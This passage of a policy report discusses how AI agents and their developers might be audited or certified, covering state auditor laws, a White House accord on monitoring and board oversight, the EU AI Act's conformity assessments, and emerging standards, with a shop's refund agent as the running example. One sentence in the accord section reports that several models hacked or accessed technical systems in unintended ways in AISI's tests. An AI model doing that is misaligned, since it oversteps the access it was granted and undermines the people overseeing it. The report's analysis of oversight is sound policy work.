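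The shop would get nothing here that resembles a certificate for its agent, because the shop is not a frontier developer and an overpaid refund is not a catastrophe. It might still learn something about the company that trained its model, such as whether anyone there has the authority to delay a release. DLA Piper notes that it remains to be seen how the published reports will affect firms that build tools with these models. A certifier of agents could use the reports as background evidence, just as a product scheme can use a management-system certificate.

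Illinois may also have trouble finding auditors. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers* that the state has ordered an audit by a profession that doesn't exist, and note that both Anthropic and OpenAI backed the law. There are a few candidates, such as METR and Apollo Research, but they mainly test models, and this audit is mostly about a company's controls. Accounting firms have experience auditing controls but not testing models.

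The federal government could also challenge the law, which passed despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). In January 2026, the Department of Justice set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*.

Other American legislators are considering similar audits. DLA Piper reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a draft bill that would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has ordered a study of whether verification organisations would work there.

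### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an agreement on AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company also checks the monitoring. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

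Under one commitment, which is directly about scope, the companies are supposed to ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, as several models did in AISI's tests. An auditor who took this seriously would have to test the models' behaviour as well as read the companies' policies. But the accord doesn't specify a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, so the six companies' auditors could each use a different one.

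The deadlines are also in an odd order. On 3 December the companies met officials and agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for a board committee to review compliance by the same date. An auditor hired on 31 December could therefore start work a month before the standards were due. It could use that time to understand the company's systems, but seems unlikely to produce a meaningful finding by the end of January.

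The accord has no penalties, and each company chooses its own auditor, but it may still matter in court. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name* (2026) argues that voluntary commitments of this kind can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. If outside audits became normal among developers, a supplier that had never let anyone test its refund agent might find it harder to defend its conduct after a large loss.

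### When the EU requires an outside examiner

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, is closer to product certification than any of the American programmes, because it requires a conformity assessment of every high-risk AI system itself. The requirements include risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

A system is high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, such as many medical devices, or if it has one of the uses listed in an annex to the Act. These uses include recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and border control. The kind of system determines who carries out the assessment.

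| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, including ones that infer emotions from a voice or face | The provider, if it has fully applied recognised European standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| The other uses listed in the annex | The provider |
| AI in products under existing safety law | Usually a notified body, under that product's own rules |

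A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out these assessments. It must be independent of the provider and can't act as its consultant. For a biometric system, it examines the provider's quality system and technical documentation, and can run its own tests if it doesn't find the provider's tests convincing. If the system passes, the body issues a certificate that lasts up to four years, or up to five for AI in products such as medical devices.

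Notified bodies do not assess most of the listed uses. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants checks its own quality system and documents, signs a declaration that the software conforms, and adds the CE mark. In ISO/IEC's terms, this is a declaration, not a certification, though a customer who sees the CE mark may not know the difference.

Self-assessment has some value because the provider must keep its evidence for ten years, authorities can demand that evidence, and a false declaration can lead to fines. But a provider that misunderstands its own product will repeat the misunderstanding in its assessment. The refund agent's supplier, for example, would sign the declaration in good faith if it had never thought of split refunds.

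The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The rule is more flexible than Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates, which any change to the agent's specification can invalidate. A provider that expects to replace its model every few months could plan for this in its first assessment, and would then have some basis for arguing that a new model isn't a substantial modification.

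None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, partly because the European standards were late. Without those standards, more biometric systems would also have gone to notified bodies, because providers can't apply an unfinished standard.

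### The refund agent in the EU

If the shop sells to customers in Paris, its refund agent is still not high-risk under the AI Act, because handling refunds isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The main duty would be to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system. The Act would not require a conformity assessment or a certificate, even if the agent overpaid every tenth customer.

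This would change if the shop let the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments. Judging whether a person is creditworthy is on the list of high-risk uses, so the agent would need a conformity assessment, though the provider would carry it out alone. That entry explicitly excludes AI used to detect financial fraud, so an agent that only flagged suspicious refund claims wouldn't become high-risk under it.

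A notified body might have to assess the agent if the shop moved it to the telephone line and had it infer from callers' voices how angry they were. Emotion recognition from a voice counts as biometric, and if the provider hadn't fully applied a recognised standard, this outside body would have to assess the system. The assessment would produce a third-party certificate for the agent.

Even that certificate might not cover the shop's $200 refund limit. The notified body would check whether staff could oversee and override the agent, and whether it was accurate enough for its intended purpose. It would examine the limit only if the provider had included it in the system's documentation or risk controls. Certification would also be an expensive way to check a refund limit, and a poor reason to start measuring customers' anger.

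### The missing standards

California's registered auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Few such standards exist for the behaviour of agents. Someone would have to define what counts as a breach, how many different situations a test must cover, how many breaches are acceptable and which changes require a new test.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's standards agency, is an obvious candidate. In February 2026 it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage industry-led standards and open protocols for agents and support research on their security and identity. NIST has asked the public how to measure and improve agents' security, and has published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and control their access. Both documents are meant to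 gather ideas, and neither sets requirements that an agent could pass or fail.

NIST's standards are usually voluntary, but other bodies can use them in their own requirements. California's agency must consider existing standards from government bodies when it writes its criteria for verification organisations, so those criteria could include a NIST test method for agents. After an executive order in September told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", NIST posted a notice that it was changing its wording, according to Arnold & Porter. Readers may therefore need to search for NIST's work under the new term.

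The International Telecommunication Union's focus group on agent trust and identity planned its first meeting for November 2026. One of the union's regular study groups may later turn the focus group's preparatory work into a formal recommendation, which would be binding only where a country adopts it or a contract requires it.

The United Kingdom has concentrated on the people who assess AI systems. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology plans a consortium to lay the foundations of an AI assurance profession. The consortium would write a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills assurers need, and guidance on the information companies should give them. A scheme to certify or register individual assurers could follow. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

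This would help with the shortage Illinois faces, and it resembles how ISC2 and ISACA work. The consortium could base its skills framework on a study of the job, as ISC2 and ISACA do for their exams. A certified assurer could still only measure the refund agent against existing requirements, so the profession also needs a technical standard.

### Who should issue the certificates?

Few people propose that a government should examine ordinary agents itself, though Feng and colleagues name the UK AI Security Institute as a possible issuer of autonomy certificates. A public issuer wouldn't depend on fees from the companies it examined, and the law could give it access to logs and models that a private firm would have to negotiate for. It could also shut down a bad agent. Senator Jerry McNerney makes a broader case for government involvement in his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s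 Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, arguing that California has to lead because Washington is "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks.

The main objection is scale. If one examiner took two weeks over each agent, a government would need about 400 examiners to get through 10,000 agents a year, and more to re-examine agents that had changed. It would also have to compete with AI companies to hire them. A public institute can reasonably test the few models that most agents run on, but it could hardly learn the rules every business sets for its agent, such as a shop's refund policy. A new administration can also change the institute's priorities or budget.

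Under a licensing scheme, many private firms would do this work while a government checked their competence. This was the idea behind SB 813, which the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) traces to Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification organisations. The federal draft bill takes a similar approach. Supporters often compare AI audits with financial ones. According to the website Citizen Portal, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition argued at a hearing on AB 1405 that businesses couldn't work without audited accounts and that registered auditors could bring the same confidence to AI. BABL AI, which audits AI systems and could gain business from the bill, also supported it.

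The analogy with accounting is only partly right. Financial auditors check accounts against detailed rules that took decades to develop, whereas an auditor of the refund agent has to decide what counts as one claim. The California Chamber of Commerce made this objection when it argued against AB 1405, according to Citizen Portal. It called the bill premature because the field lacks objective standards, and warned that a registry without them would breed distrust. The Business Software Alliance (2025), which represents software companies, also opposed an earlier version of the bill. Both groups have members that would have to pay for audits. Still, the Chamber is right that a government can't judge an auditor's competence well until it knows what a competent audit contains.

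Auditors learn what a standard should include partly by doing audits, so waiting for finished standards would slow that learning. California's timetable is a fair compromise. The agency has until 2028 to set criteria for the voluntary organisations and until 2029 to open the compulsory registry, which leaves a year to learn from the voluntary scheme before enforcing the compulsory one.

The remaining option is an industry body. CISSP and CISA both come from professional associations, and employers accept them without a law requiring it. AIUC and the Cloud Security Alliance are trying to win the same acceptance for agent certificates, and the signatories of the White House accord have said they will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. People who build agents know how agents fail and can revise a standard faster than a legislature can. If AIUC updates its requirements every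 quarter, it could publish about eight more versions before California's registry has to open.

But ISC2 certifies individuals, none of whom can do much to lower the pass mark. An industry body for agents would certify the products of its own members or customers, and a few large ones could provide most of its income. TRUSTe similarly depended on income from the websites it certified. The six companies in the accord would in effect write the test for their own models.

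Buyers could provide some of the missing pressure. If the retailers' association wrote the requirements, the businesses that pay for overpaid refunds would decide how many were acceptable. Customers would still need protection from someone else, because a shop saves money when its agent wrongly refuses a refund.
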